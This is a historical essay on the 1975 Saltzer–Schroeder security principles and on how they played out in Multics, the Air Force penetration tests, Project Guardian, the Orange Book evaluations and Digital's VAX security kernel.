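# Fifty years of the Saltzer–Schroeder security principles in practice

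## The 1975 paper and its ten principles

The Saltzer–Schroeder principles are guidelines for designing computer systems that prevent unauthorized people from reading or changing information. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published them in September 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a long tutorial in the engineering journal *Proceedings of the IEEE*. They recommended eight principles and added two from physical security that they thought fitted computers imperfectly. University courses still teach the list. For example, Levchenko's slides for a computer security class, *Principles* (2017), reproduce the journal page on which it begins. Builders of operating systems, web browsers, processors and corporate networks have followed parts of the list and abandoned others.

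### Many users, one machine

On a time-sharing system, users typed at separate terminals while one computer switched rapidly between their programs. Those users often needed different authority over the same information. In Saltzer and Schroeder's airline example, a reservation agent makes and cancels bookings for passengers whose names he can supply, and a boarding agent also prints the full passenger list for his flights. The airline may want to keep that list from the reservation agent so that a police request for it reaches the right level of management.

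The problem is harder because the intruder may hold a valid account. MIT had met this on CTSS, its earlier time-sharing system. According to *Implementation of Security Concepts in a Large-Scale System*, a bulletin from the project that built CTSS's successor, several users tried to interfere with how the system ran, and their attempts showed that its accounting data needed the highest degree of protection.

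An intruder can read information, alter it, or stop its owner from using it. To prevent all of this, a designer must close every route, including routes nobody has thought of. Ordinary testing helps very little because ordinary use never touches the forbidden routes. Saltzer and Schroeder reported that users had obtained information they had no right to in every penetration exercise, across a large number of general-purpose systems. Researchers were looking for construction methods that would systematically exclude flaws, but no complete method existed for large systems. In the meantime, Saltzer and Schroeder offered eight principles drawn from experience.

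Commercial practice was well behind even that. IBM's Disk Operating System for the System/370, one of the most widely used products of the day, could not stop a determined user from reaching all stored information. IBM did not make it a standard feature until 1970 to prevent one user from reading another's portion of main memory. Customers who needed secrecy often gave the whole machine to one job at a time.

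### Kernels, lists and owners

A process is a running program. The processor has a special bit that must be on for a program to change the registers that determine which parts of memory a process can reach. Rights of this kind are called privileges. The kernel, the core of the operating system, runs with the bit on. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote of a "protected kernel" as something still to be achieved. It would contain the minimum set of functions that protection requires, separated from everything else. They complained that in most systems an unreasonable amount of software ran without constraint, mixed in with the parts that mattered. Later writers use the term "trusted computing base" for all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a system's security to hold. The 1975 paper expresses the same concern but does not use the term.

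An access control list is attached to a file and records who may use the file and how. Multics, the time-sharing system that MIT developed with Honeywell, gave every process a label that its user could not forge, such as `Jones.Inventory.a` for the user Jones working on the project Inventory in a compartment named "a". A list entry of `*.Inventory.*` with `rw` let every member of that project read and write the file. The main alternative is a capability, an unforgeable ticket that gives access to whoever presents it. Checking a ticket is quicker than searching a list, but an owner has trouble revoking access once the ticket has been copied.

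Under discretionary access control, a file's owner may change its access list. Under mandatory access control, which Saltzer and Schroeder called nondiscretionary, the system's policy sets limits that users and their programs cannot change. They wanted mandatory control mainly because of borrowed software, more than disobedient staff. A company that buys a sorting program has to let it read the data it sorts. If the program runs with the full authority of the employee who started it, it can also copy the data and give outsiders access to the copy. A mandatory rule prevents this. The program might still signal to an accomplice by varying how it uses the shared machine, and Saltzer and Schroeder suspected that nobody could stop this completely.

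### Nine principles, then seven, five and eight

Saltzer had been revising his list for two years. The earliest known version, his March 1973 draft *Protection and the Control of Information Sharing in Multics*, has nine principles. Two of them describe features, one letting departments administer their own protection and the other letting users build schemes that the designers had not foreseen. In the conference version that August, *Protection and Control of Information Sharing in Multics* (1973), he moved these two under a separate heading, "functional objectives", which left seven principles.

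The July 1974 journal version of Saltzer's *Protection and the Control of Information Sharing in Multics* lists five principles: grant access by permission, check every access, do not rely on a secret design, give least privilege, and make the interface easy to use. Saltzer had dropped the advice that every designer should understand the system's protection goals and the rule to keep the design simple and small, which he had earlier described as tiresome to hear.

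Within three months, Saltzer and Schroeder (1974) had restored simplicity in an October draft of *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. They also added separation of privilege, which they credited to Roger Needham of Cambridge University, and least common mechanism, which came from Gerald Popek. The resulting eight principles were published in 1975 with few changes. The paper gives an argument for each but no measurements. Much of the experience behind them came from one ambitious system, and Saltzer admitted that the team had put some of the principles into words only while designing it.

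### The eight principles and a payroll file

Suppose a company keeps its payroll in one file on a time-shared machine that every department uses. Clerks enter the hours, managers look up their own staff's pay, and the finance director wants totals.

*Economy of mechanism* means keeping the protection mechanism small and simple enough to inspect. A mistake that opens an unwanted access path doesn't disrupt normal use, so someone has to find it by reading the code line by line, which is only feasible if the program is small. The company would therefore put its rules about who can see which salary in one short program and format payslips elsewhere.

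*Fail-safe defaults* deny access unless someone has explicitly granted it. Saltzer and Schroeder trace the idea to a suggestion by E. L. Glaser in 1965. It makes mistakes easier to notice. If an administrator forgets to add a new clerk to the list of people allowed to open the payroll file, the clerk can't open it and soon complains. If the company kept a list of people barred from the file and forgot a name, that person could read everyone's salary for years before anybody noticed.

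*Complete mediation* requires the system to check every access to every object for authority. This applies during start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as normal running, so an engineer who restores the payroll from a backup tape faces the same check as a clerk. It also requires a foolproof way of identifying who is asking. A clerk who moves to the sales department on Tuesday should lose access to the payroll file that day, even if she has it open. Saltzer and Schroeder therefore wanted designers to be sceptical of any scheme that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check. In their 1974 draft, they credit the principle to James Anderson, whose report for the US Air Force built the idea of a reference monitor around it.

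Under *open design*, security must not depend on keeping the design secret, but on keeping passwords and keys secret, which is easier. The company can then let outside auditors read the payroll program without weakening it, and a sceptical customer can examine a system before relying on it. Saltzer and Schroeder added that nobody can realistically keep a widely distributed system secret anyway. In a footnote, they acknowledged that some people used to military security agreed that a mechanism should not rely on an attacker's ignorance, but would still have hidden the design, because secrecy makes a break-in harder and especially increases the risk of getting caught.

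*Separation of privilege* requires two independent keys or conditions for access, as with a bank's safe-deposit box. For example, if one clerk enters a pay rise and a second person has to approve it before the file changes, no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to cause an improper change. The name is easy to confuse with privilege separation, a later term for splitting a program into parts so that only a small part holds powerful rights. That technique doesn't require a second key and owes more to the principle of least privilege.

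Under *least privilege*, each program and user has only the rights the task needs. A program that prints payslips, for example, can read salaries but not change them, so a bug in it may produce a wrong payslip but leaves the salary record intact. The principle also helps when a salary has been changed improperly, because investigators need to examine only the few programs that had the right to change it.

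*Least common mechanism* means minimizing the mechanisms that several users share and depend on. A shared mechanism, especially a shared variable, may carry information from one user to another, and it has to satisfy every user. A company's tax calculation, for example, could be part of the supervisor, where all departments depend on it, or of a library from which the payroll office takes its own copy. Saltzer and Schroeder preferred the library because users who distrust the routine can replace it, and a mistake in it harms only those who chose to run it.

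*Psychological acceptability* means making protection easy enough that people routinely apply it correctly. A manager thinks of "my staff's pay". If the system makes him translate that into segments, modes and directory permissions, he will make errors, and nobody complains about an error that grants too much access. Saltzer had listed the complexity of the user interface as one of the two most serious weaknesses of Multics.

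### Two principles the authors doubted

*Work factor* is the effort needed to defeat a mechanism, compared with the attacker's resources. A designer can calculate it for passwords. There are 26⁴, or 456,976, possible four-letter passwords. Someone typing guesses at a terminal would need a very long time to try them all, while a computer trying a million a second would finish in under half a second.

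Work factor is hard to apply to much of computer protection, which does not work like a password. A correct memory check may be logically impossible to defeat by systematic attack, so the intruder has to wait for a hardware fault or look for a programming error. Saltzer and Schroeder saw no reliable way to estimate how long either would take. Their 1974 draft had presented work factor without this reservation, as one of two considerations for reviewing a finished design, both from the RAND researchers Turn and Shapiro. They dropped the other, comparing the cost of protection with the value of the information, from the printed list.

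*Compromise recording* means reliably recording a breach that was not prevented. Saltzer and Schroeder give the example of a flimsy filing cabinet with a strong padlock. A thief can get in, but the next user will find the damage. For the payroll, the system would record when someone last opened the file. In October 1974 they called such mechanisms "very valuable". By 1975 they had recognized the objection that a successful intruder leaves no physical damage and can cover any other traces, including by altering the record. The objection is strongest where the log is stored on the machine under attack, as it was in their examples.

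### Where the principles conflict

Checking every access takes time. In a system that searches an access control list on each reference to memory, one read turns into several. Saltzer and Schroeder's remedy was a hidden "shadow" register. The first time a process uses a file, the hardware searches the list and loads a capability into the register, and later references use that capability without another search. As a result, removing a transferred clerk from the payroll file's list does not affect a process that has already loaded the capability. A designer can restore full revocation by clearing every shadow register in the machine after a change to a list, but this loses some of the speed gained.

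Simplicity also competes with features. Access lists of varying length are awkward to store, so one popular design allowed exactly three entries: the file's creator, one group, and everybody. This design is easy to build and inspect, but it can't handle a payroll file that clerks need to write and managers only need to read, because that requires two groups. The company must either give the managers write access they don't need or make them ask a clerk for the information.

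Saltzer's own system, Multics, departed from the principle of fail-safe defaults for convenience. An owner could grant a file to a whole project and then exclude one member by name, although the principle bases access on permission rather than exclusion. The alternative was to list every other member of the project, which Saltzer judged clumsy. A more serious problem was the size of the most protected area, where an error in any module could undo the protection of the whole system. It held about 300 of the roughly 2,000 program modules in Multics, with too much intricate code for anyone to audit line by line. Saltzer gave three reasons for its size: the designers had put functions there to avoid calls across the protection boundary, which they expected to be slow; the team had hurried to get a first version running; and in places they had not understood a subsystem well enough to separate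 the parts that needed protecting. He thought a redesign might cut the code in that area by as much as a factor of ten.

None of this contradicts the 1975 paper, which presents the principles as warnings rather than absolute rules. A violation was a reason to look again at the design and make sure that the trouble was accounted for or did not matter. A list of the principles a system keeps and breaks is therefore not much use without answers to four questions about the circumstances. How much did the principle slow the system down or make it incompatible with programs people already used? Who was affected by those drawbacks, and did they have a say in the decision? Why did the builders adopt the principle when they did, whether because of an attack, a customer's demand, a regulation or their own conviction? And what happened afterwards to the system and the people who relied on it?

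## Multics, the Anderson report and the Air Force penetration test, 1972–1976

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) advised the US Air Force on how to obtain computers that could keep military secrets. It is dated October 1972, almost three years before Saltzer and Schroeder published their eight principles, so the principles cannot have influenced it. Anderson had some influence on the principles, since Saltzer and Schroeder credit him with complete mediation in their 1974 draft. Both texts drew on experience with Multics, and their contributors sat on some of the same committees.

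### What the Air Force wanted

Anderson and Saltzer had both served on a task force that the Defense Department's research agency, ARPA, organized in October 1967. *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (Ware, 1970) set out its findings. Edward Glaser, whose 1965 suggestion led to the principle of fail-safe defaults, chaired the technical panel. Ware warned that operating systems were too large for anyone to test every set of conditions that might arise. He thought the most serious software risk was probably a gap that the designers had not foreseen and an attacker could search for. The task force had also meant to recommend a research program, but according to *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972), it found the problem so poorly understood that it recommended a more limited one than planned. The government kept Ware's report classified until October 1975,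 a month after Saltzer and Schroeder's paper came out.

Lipner, a member of Anderson's panel, highlights two of its conclusions that were awkward for the armed services in his 2015 history, *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*. The panel concluded that no existing technology could protect secrets on a machine that also served people without security clearance, and that ordinary commercial software was unlikely to help. The Air Force already needed computers that people with different clearances could share. Its Military Airlift Command ran a largely unclassified cargo and passenger service, but occasionally had to hide a mission that used the same aircraft and crews. It wanted to keep data about these secret missions on a computer that uncleared staff also used. The Air Force Data Services Center in the Pentagon wanted programmers with Secret clearance to write models that analysts would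 then run on Top Secret data.

Both requests went to the Electronic Systems Division in Massachusetts. Roger Schell, an Air Force major with an MIT doctorate for work on Multics, joined the division in 1971. His commanding officer pressed him to seek expert support for his plans, which led to a panel chaired by Glaser. The panel met six times between February and September 1972, and Anderson wrote its report.

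The panel worried most about what Anderson called the malicious user, someone with a valid account who writes programs to take over the operating system. Military sites guarded against this threat by requiring everyone who used a machine to be cleared to the level of the most secret file on it. They also kept separate computers for separate jobs, wiped machines between jobs, and ran classified work at night with the remote terminals disconnected.

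The panel put the cost of these precautions at about $100 million a year. It added $5 million for physical security to the $342 million the Air Force spent each year on data-processing staff and equipment. It estimated, conservatively in its view, that the precautions raised the cost of an average system by 40 percent, within a range from 10 percent to more than 100. A 40 percent surcharge included in a total of $347 million comes to about $99 million. (Anderson's footnote describes the 40 percent as a share of the total, which would give $139 million, so he probably meant a surcharge.) Even a much lower figure would have far exceeded the $8 million over six years that the panel wanted for a prototype secure system.

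The Anderson panel thought that someone familiar with the target could find and exploit a flaw in virtually any current system for less than $3,000. Repairs barely made attacks harder. After one successful break-in, a manufacturer and its customer spent 10 to 15 person-years making more than 250 changes to a large operating system, and a second attempt succeeded in less than a person-week. Anderson knew of no test team that had ever failed, and he added that a failure would prove nothing, because the team might have missed a flaw.

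### The reference monitor

Anderson's alternative to patching was to design the checks first and build the system around them. A reference monitor stands between every program and whatever the program wants to use, such as a file, a device or another program. It compares each request with a list of the permitted ones. Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that does this:

- nobody can tamper with it;
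- the system always invokes it;
- it is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Anderson's second requirement is very close to complete mediation. The third resembles economy of mechanism but is stricter, since Anderson wanted assurance that the analysis had left nothing out. Tamper resistance is not a separate principle in the 1975 list, although Saltzer and Schroeder took it for granted when they wrote about a protected kernel. The list of permitted requests also works like a fail-safe default, because the monitor refuses anything that is not on it. Anderson's requirements do not cover requiring a second key or ease of use. He was specifying a device to keep hostile programmers away from classified files, a narrower job than advising designers in general.

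Anderson used GCOS III, a Honeywell operating system, to show how a system could fail these requirements. A hardware register confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But a program had to call the supervisor to read or write a file, and most of the supervisor ran with that check suspended, so the system didn't always invoke it. Code that can bypass the monitor needs the same scrutiny as the monitor, so the supervisor would have to be treated as part of it. With its supporting software, however, the supervisor ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse.

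Schell used the term "security kernel" for the software that implements a reference monitor. The panel thought Multics and similar machines were the best starting point for building such a kernel.

### Protection in Multics

Multics kept files in segments, blocks of memory with their own numbers and lengths. For each segment in use, a process had a descriptor that recorded whether it could read, write or execute the segment, and the processor checked the descriptor at every reference. The supervisor filled in the descriptor from the segment's access control list when the process first requested the segment. If the list later changed, the supervisor marked every active descriptor for that segment so that the list would be checked again at the next reference. Multics could therefore reuse the result of a check without letting users keep access that had been revoked.

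Multics divided programs by privilege into eight rings, numbered 0 to 7. The core of the supervisor ran in ring 0, the most privileged, and ordinary users' programs ran in ring 4. A program could call a more privileged ring only through special segments called gates. The first Multics machine, the 645, had no hardware for rings, so the supervisor simulated them. It kept a separate set of descriptors for each ring and switched sets whenever a program crossed from one ring to another, which took time.

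Multics also largely avoided buffer overflows, in which a program copies too much data into a reserved space and the excess overwrites something else, often the address from which the program will continue. An attacker who controls the excess can make the machine run his own instructions. In *Thirty Years Later*, a 2002 retrospective on their evaluation of Multics, Karger and Schell found essentially no buffer overflows in the published history of its security problems. They gave much of the credit to PL/I, the language the team used for most of the system. A PL/I string has a declared maximum length, and the compiled program cuts off anything beyond it. In C, by contrast, a zero byte marks the end of a string, and the programmer has to make sure that the string fits.

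The hardware also helped protect against buffer overflows. Multics marked data as non-executable, which blocks the usual form of the attack and in effect applies least privilege to memory. Its stack, where a program keeps its return addresses, grew upwards, so an overflow ran into unused space instead of a return address.

In a 1965 conference paper, the Multics designers disclaimed any protection against "sustained and intelligently conceived espionage". Van Vleck quotes the paper in *B2 Security Evaluation*, a history edited by one of the designers. By the early 1970s they had grown more confident and considered Multics "securable" at a well-managed site.

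### The evaluation

The Air Force proposed a project to strengthen Multics for the Data Services Center, but Honeywell declined, saying Multics was already secure enough. Schell and Paul Karger, a second lieutenant who had worked on Multics as an MIT undergraduate, carried out the evaluation to produce evidence that it wasn't. The work took less than half of one person's time. They aimed to find one weakness each in the hardware, the software and the operating procedures. They developed their attacks on an Air Force Multics machine in upstate New York, then used them on the one at MIT, where the Air Force had bought computer time for the purpose. They published in June 1974, after every hole they described had been repaired.

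To test the hardware, Karger and Schell wrote a program that attempted one forbidden or security-sensitive operation a minute, and ran it for 1,100 hours. No component failed, but the program revealed that one unusual arrangement of instructions made the processor skip the access check, so customers' machines did not provide the complete mediation that the Multics design included. Honeywell indicated informally that the error came from a modification to the MIT machine, which engineers then repeated at every other site.

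One software flaw was in how ring 0 checked the addresses that user programs passed to it. Ring 0 first checked that the user had a right to the data at an address, then used the address again to write its result. Karger and Schell supplied an address that changed each time the machine followed it. It led to a harmless location during the check, but when ring 0 wrote its result, it led to a location that only ring 0 was allowed to change.

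A second flaw came from an attempt to make Multics faster. The 645 had a "master mode" in which the processor skipped access checks, and the original design confined master-mode code to ring 0. One such routine, the signaller, handled errors in users' programs, such as division by zero. Every error required a slow switch into ring 0 and back, so the designers moved the signaller into the users' ring. They thought this was safe because a program could enter master-mode code only at its first instruction, where a test rejected bad calls. But the code that handled a rejected call jumped to an address taken from a register that the user could set. An attacker could make a bad call and have the processor jump to any address he chose, still in master mode. The designers had discussed a special audit of such code but never carried it out.

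Support for more programming languages led to a third flaw. The designers had locked a register that pointed to the user's stack, and code throughout ring 0 relied on this. They later removed the lock because it made some languages extremely difficult to implement. They began an audit of ring 0 to find the code that depended on the lock, but never finished. Karger and Schell guessed correctly that an auditor would have missed something in so much code.

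These flaws let Karger and Schell alter the supposedly unforgeable identity that the supervisor had recorded for them. They could then act as any user, including the system administrator, while the list of logged-in users still showed their real names. Multics also recorded when each file was last changed, and staff checked those dates for signs of tampering with the system's libraries. Karger and Schell defeated this audit trail by changing a file and then restoring its old date with a routine intended for recovering backups. In a paper published the following year, Saltzer and Schroeder objected to compromise recording because an intruder could tamper with the record in this way.

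The penetrations took an estimated 257 hours of work and $1,560 of computer time. Karger and Schell thought a recent computer science graduate with nine months' experience programming Multics could have carried them out. Both men had belonged to the Multics team, but they used no privileged accounts at MIT, where any user could read the source code.

Honeywell's next machine, the 6180, had rings in hardware, which stopped the attacks Karger and Schell had developed on the 645. The new system had its own flaws, one of which gave ordinary users access to functions reserved for administrators. Finding and exploiting it took less than five hours of work. In September 1973 the Air Force team used it to send an unauthorized message to the operator's console at Honeywell's plant in Phoenix. Honeywell did not identify the cause until the following March.

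Karger and Schell still rated Multics well above its competitors. They considered it suitable, with some additions, for a site where every user had at least a Secret clearance. But they thought restructuring it around a security kernel was essential for a site open to hostile users.

Honeywell's main addition was mandatory access control, with labels that stopped users from reading files above their clearance or copying secret information into less secret files. Van Vleck reports that the money came from ARPA and from a Honeywell office that hoped to sell computers to the Pentagon. The Air Force wanted a standard commercial product because it expected to pay less and to benefit from maintenance done for other customers. Honeywell therefore shipped the controls to every customer, with all users and files at the lowest level until a site changed them. Karger and Schell thought this mattered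 because Multics application developers had to make their programs work with the controls. On systems where such controls were optional, many developers didn't know they existed. Government evaluators gave the enhanced Multics a B2 security rating in 1985.

### A trapdoor in the Pentagon

Karger and Schell also wanted to know whether a spy could plant a flaw in Multics and have Honeywell deliver it. A trapdoor is a hidden way past a system's checks, usually opened by a secret key so that nobody triggers it by accident during testing. On the 645 at MIT, Karger and Schell added a trapdoor to a ring 0 routine that let any caller who supplied a particular 72-bit password read or change any word that ring 0 could reach. They put the trapdoor in the binary instructions, where nobody reading the source code would see it. After they briefed Honeywell in the spring of 1973, the company recompiled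 the routine to keep the trapdoor from reaching other sites.

They planted another on the 6180 development system at MIT. They had disarmed this one, and it needed a change of one instruction to become harmful. Honeywell distributed it to customers, and Karger and Schell confirmed that it had reached the machine in the Pentagon. Their 1974 report even hinted at it. Nobody found it for roughly another year, until an intensive security audit at General Motors, which also ran Multics, came across an odd error code. (Karger and Schell also write that they left no trapdoors behind when the analysis ended. That fits the General Motors discovery only if they didn't count a disarmed one.)

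A compiler translates human-readable source code into binary instructions for the machine, so recompiling from clean source removes any change made to the old binary. The Pentagon's contract required Honeywell to hand over the source code for this reason. But the 1974 report described how an attacker could get around this defence by altering the compiler. The altered compiler would add a trapdoor when it translated part of the supervisor. When it translated the compiler's own source code, it would add the instructions for both changes to the new compiler. It would otherwise behave normally. The Multics compiler was written in PL/I and had to translate itself, so the trapdoor could survive a complete rebuild of the system from clean source. Karger and Schell estimated that this attack would cost perhaps five times as much as the ones they had carried out.

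Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, built a compiler trapdoor of this kind into an early version of Unix and described it in his 1984 Turing Award paper. He attributed the idea to an "unknown Air Force document" and asked for a better citation. According to Karger and Schell, the document was their Multics evaluation. They gave him a new copy, and he corrected the citation in a 1989 reprint.

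The compiler trapdoor limits what anyone can learn by inspecting source code. Inspection can reveal programmers' mistakes, and Karger and Schell found several flaws this way, but it can't show whether the machine is running a faithful translation of the source. The trusted computing base therefore includes the compiler and the compiler that built it. Anderson had seen part of this problem in 1972, when he wanted developers either to certify that their compilers were free of trapdoors or to check the output independently.

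### Project Guardian

Schell started Project Guardian in 1975 to give Multics the security kernel that the evaluation had called for. Honeywell, MIT and MITRE, a non-profit research contractor for the Air Force, took part. Van Vleck puts ring 0 at about 44,000 lines of code in 1974 and trusted processes at another 10,000. Many of these lines had nothing to do with security. For example, ring 0 included the dynamic linker, which connects a running program to the routines it calls, though ring 0 itself never needed it.

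Saltzer led the MIT group and Schroeder belonged to it, so they were trying to apply economy of mechanism to their own system at about the time they published it as a principle. The group built prototypes that moved functions out of ring 0 one at a time. These looked likely to halve the kernel, well short of the factor of ten that Saltzer had once thought possible, and they slowed the system noticeably. The smaller kernel never reached customers. Van Vleck writes that solving the performance problems and putting the changes into the product would have taken a lot more work, and the Multics developers didn't have the resources.

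The project's participants and historians disagree about who was responsible for its cancellation in 1976. Karger and Schell say Air Force Systems Command ordered an end to all Air Force computer security work that August, although the work was going well, cost little by military standards and had support from users in the Army, Navy and Air Force. Van Vleck attributes the order to the Office of the Secretary of Defense. Lipner describes a slower collapse in which Air Force headquarters never fully supported the funding, largely because some senior executives believed industry would solve any problem worth solving. By 1976, he says, Schell's complicated arrangement for funding from the Air Force, ARPA and Honeywell had failed.

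The first two accounts are compatible if the Secretary's office passed its order down through the command, although neither source says so. Of the three accounts, only Lipner's gives a motive. He also reports that ARPA, part of the Defense Department, stepped in to keep security research going after the cancellation, so the whole department had probably not turned against the research. Lipner says work on the new Multics stopped early in the design phase, whereas Karger and Schell call the effort "quite successful". Neither side was neutral, since Schell had founded the project and Lipner had worked on the Air Force's security research at MITRE.

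Multics kept its large ring 0. The Data Services Center eventually installed six Multics machines, two of which held information at more than one level of secrecy. It allowed only people with security clearance to use the machines that handled classified work.

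## The Orange Book and government buying power, 1983–1999

The US Defense Department's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, called the Orange Book after the colour of its cover, sorted commercial computer systems into seven classes of security. The department published it in August 1983 and issued the definitive version in 1985. Several of its authors and reviewers had worked on the Anderson report or on Project Guardian, a cancelled effort to build a secure Multics with government money. Under the new plan, manufacturers would build secure systems themselves because agencies would want to buy products with good ratings.

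### From building systems to grading them

After Guardian ended, ARPA helped pay for at least four secure operating systems. The KVM and KSOS projects tried to fit security kernels into IBM's VM/370 and Unix, respectively. A group at UCLA worked on a kernel for a minicomputer, and Honeywell developed SCOMP, which had started as the communications computer for the new Multics. Lipner points out that government contractors ran all of these projects, and that even SCOMP belonged to Honeywell's contracting arm. Nobody had yet worked on getting the results into the products that agencies bought.

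Steve Walker, who had managed ARPA's security research, moved to the Office of the Secretary of Defense in 1978. Around that time he turned the department towards writing criteria and evaluating whatever vendors chose to build. Lipner could not establish why. Walker's oral history does not mention the change. Sheila Brand, the Orange Book's main author, traced it to a 1977 workshop, but the workshop's report never called for evaluating commercial products. Vendors disliked evaluation less than the prospect of building to government specifications.

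The evaluators also needed a parent agency, and the National Security Agency (NSA) was the obvious candidate. MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997), in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, describe a clash of cultures there. The NSA's communications security staff worked in secret and told contractors exactly what to make, whereas computer security had grown up among academics who needed to publish. George Jelen, an NSA officer, reasoned that if someone could prove a system impenetrable, secrecy would add nothing. His argument goes a little further than the principle of open design.

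In 1980 Walker proposed putting the centre in the National Bureau of Standards, a civilian agency. When he told the NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, Inman pounded his desk and threatened to go to the President. Inman then offered to house the centre at the NSA, separate from the communications side, a compromise he had already settled with Walker's boss without Walker's knowledge. The centre opened in 1981 with Roger Schell as deputy director and later became the National Computer Security Center. It gradually lost its autonomy, and in 1990 the NSA folded the centre's research and evaluation work into communications security.

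### What the classes required

Each class included the requirements of the class below it. The table lists each class's main additions, the 1975 principles closest to them, and the systems that Schell or the first public draft named in 1982 as likely members.

| Class | Main additions | Closest 1975 principles | Examples named in 1982 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | None | None | Unevaluated products |
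| C1 | Discretionary access control | Complete mediation, in part | Unix and other mature commercial systems |
| C2 | Audit records for individual users; clearing of reused storage | Compromise recording; least common mechanism, in part | RACF, ACF2 and Top Secret, all add-ons for IBM's MVS |
| B1 | Labels and mandatory access control | Complete mediation, extended to labels | Honeywell's GCOS III, modified for the military |
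| B2 | A formal model of the security policy; modules designed for least privilege | Least privilege | Multics, modified for the Pentagon |
| B3 | A layered design with complexity kept to a minimum | Economy of mechanism | Multics with the kernel that Guardian never finished |
| A1 | Proof that the design specification agrees with the policy model | None new; stronger assurance | KVM, KSOS, SCOMP |

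The Orange Book's classes match the 1975 list only loosely because they drew more on Anderson's reference monitor. The criteria required compromise recording, which Saltzer and Schroeder had doubted, starting near the bottom of the scale. For psychological acceptability, they required little more than manuals for users and administrators. They adopted open design only partly, since vendors had to show their designs to the evaluators but did not have to publish them.

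The meaning of economy of mechanism changed. Anderson had wanted a mechanism "small enough" for complete analysis. From the first public draft onwards, the criteria required "sufficiently simple organization and complexity". Schaefer, who contributed to the Orange Book, explains the change in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*. Some companies had limited the length of each module, so their programmers ended modules early and continued in the next one, which made the whole harder to follow. The new wording was more sensible, but it also allowed very large kernels.

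The Orange Book also scaled back earlier plans for mathematical proof. In 1979, Grace Nibaldi of MITRE had proposed a scale whose upper levels extended proof from the design to the program's source code, but the available tools could not support this. On one program of about 4,000 lines, trained specialists verified two to six lines per working day. At that rate, one specialist would have needed roughly 7 to 20 years to verify SCOMP's kernel, which had about 10,000 lines. Fewer than 200 people had the skills to do this work. The Orange Book therefore required proof of the design only, even at A1.

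Robert Boyer and J Moore, who built theorem-proving software, called verifying only the design a "travesty of mathematical proof", since a verified design doesn't show what the running program does. Peter Neumann of the research institute SRI replied that proofs about code were irrelevant if the specification was wrong, and that by the time anyone finished them, the vendor would be three or four versions ahead. The Multics compiler trapdoor supports Boyer and Moore, because a proof about the design could not have revealed it. But engineers on Digital Equipment Corporation's later VAX kernel found several bugs just by writing the formal specification.

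The evaluation centre made formal verification harder than necessary. It endorsed three sets of verification tools, whose developers then had to convert them to run on Multics while other programmers were moving to stand-alone machines. The endorsed tools also became subject to export controls. Walker complained to NSA management that its staff were killing the technologies they ought to promote.

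Schell's colleagues at the centre expected vendors to pass C2 quickly, add the labels required for B1, and then begin the real work at B2. The staff nicknamed B1 "mandatory access control training wheels". An early draft required B1 systems to carry labels but not to stop a program from copying secret data into a less secret file. The final version restored that requirement so that application developers would face the same conditions at every labelled class. The authors assumed that mandatory controls would soon be everywhere.

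### RACF and the first evaluations

IBM's RACF controlled access to files on mainframes running MVS. The 1982 draft had cited it as a typical C2 product, but in 1984 evaluators rated it C1. According to Lipner, people at the time attributed the lower rating to storage reuse. Deleting a file usually leaves its contents on the disk, where the next user to receive that space may be able to read them. C2 required the system to prevent this, but IBM's engineers thought doing so would slow the machine too much.

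A competing add-on, ACF2, included the control and received a C2 at about the same time, so the slowdown was acceptable for at least one product that did the same job on the same operating system. Lipner relied only on discussions from the time, because the documents he found don't explain the rating, and he gives no measurement of the slowdown. If his explanation is right, IBM accepted a lower rating to save processing time, and the risk fell on customers whose deleted data stayed on shared disks.

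Other vendors had trouble with the wording. C2 required access control over "named objects", a phrase that was clear to people who had worked together on Air Force and ARPA projects, but most of the evaluators came from outside that group. Evaluators and vendors argued over whether a channel between two programs counted as a named object, and how far login and auditing rules applied to operators who could walk up to the machine. The drafters had removed the examples from the final text, so the two sides had no reference system for settling such questions. In March 1988, an evaluator on an online forum for these disputes defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security". The forum collected more than 2,500 entries between 1985 and 2000.

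The evaluators also began to demand full design documents for C2 and B1 products, although the Orange Book required little at those levels. Vendors hired staff to write the documents, which Lipner says were meant to satisfy evaluators and did not guide developers. Another vendor had put its administrative functions on a separate computer with no outside users or untrusted programs, but the evaluators still insisted that its trusted computing base be isolated from attack.

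By 1990, only two general-purpose operating systems, Multics and SCOMP, had passed evaluation at B2 or above, as had one secure network product. Three products had reached B1. Vendors had completed twelve C2 evaluations, some for successive versions of the same product.

### The VAX security kernel

The most thorough attempt by a major manufacturer to sell an A1 system began in a Mexican restaurant in Palo Alto in 1981. Lipner and Paul Karger, who had penetrated Multics with Schell, were working on Digital's VAX computers. Karger, Zurko and colleagues list the project's five goals in *A VMM Security Kernel for the VAX Architecture*. The kernel had to meet every A1 requirement and run on ordinary VAX hardware, with changes only to the processor's microcode, its lowest level of instructions. It had to run applications written for Digital's two operating systems, VMS and ULTRIX-32, a version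 of Unix. It also had to run at an acceptable speed and have the quality of a commercial product.

A conventional kernel would have needed an extra layer to imitate VMS. That layer would have cost about as much to write as VMS itself, and Digital would have had to update it with every VMS release. The team decided that the "limited market" for A1 systems could not cover the expense. They instead built a virtual machine monitor, which makes one computer behave like several, each with its own operating system. The kernel then had to imitate only the processor, which was simpler than VMS and changed less often.

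Every virtual machine and virtual disk had secrecy and integrity labels, which the kernel compared before allowing access. An intruder who took over VMS inside one virtual machine could at worst affect others that shared its disks. But the kernel handled each virtual disk as a single object, so it still relied on VMS to separate the files on the disk.

The VAX had four protection rings and VMS used them all, which left none for the new kernel. The engineers gave the kernel the innermost ring and made the two inner rings of each virtual machine share the VAX's second ring. This removed the barrier between VMS's two inner rings, but they considered the change harmless because VMS already let any program in its second ring enter the first at will.

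To keep the kernel simple, the team left out features that customers might have expected. The kernel did not move pages of memory to disk when space ran short, so every active virtual machine had to fit into physical memory. It also did not support fast network connections. The engineers avoided shared pools of storage inside the kernel because one virtual machine might have used them to signal another. They arranged the code in layers, each of which could call only the layers beneath it.

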